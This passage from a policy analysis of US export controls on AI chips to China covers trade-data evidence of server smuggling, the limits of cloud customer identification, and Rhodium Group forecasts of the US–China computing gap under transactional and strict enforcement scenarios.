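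Part of the evidence from Nanos and colleagues is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the servers contain AI chips because servers from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. These high prices are good evidence of AI chips but don't prove that each shipment was illegal.

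Customer identification in the cloud does nothing about smuggled chips, because their users have no cloud provider to identify them. If tenants who lose access to rented chips turn to smugglers, the model overstates how much restricted computing a licence requirement stops. BIS would need inspections and shipping records to measure the size of that overstatement.

### Two forecasts of the computing gap

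Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by a research firm that specializes in China, compares two directions for US policy. In the transactional scenario, Chinese companies may rent American computing power, but only through the large US cloud companies. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws permission to sell H200s to China. Rhodium measures the result as the ratio between computing power installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese companies:

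| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves a larger gap in every case, but by 2030 its advantage depends heavily on how much China's own factories produce. The strict scenario also assumes an end to smuggling and H200 sales, so the forecast cannot show how much of the difference comes from limiting remote access. It does not settle whether tighter controls would make Chinese production grow faster, as their opponents expect.

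The transactional scenario is close to the best case for identification without a ban. US cloud companies would know their Chinese tenants, the government could demand information about them, and American firms would keep the revenue. BIS could create something similar now by granting § 744.24 licences mainly to US providers and requiring regular reports on their tenants. Even this would need a licence requirement, because without one a Chinese developer could choose a provider that reports to nobody. Rhodium similarly treats an end to smuggling and unregulated remote access as a precondition for either approach.

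Rhodium considers a muddled path between the two scenarios most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. A provider might then identify a tenant correctly, apply for a licence and wait months for a decision that depends mostly on trade talks.
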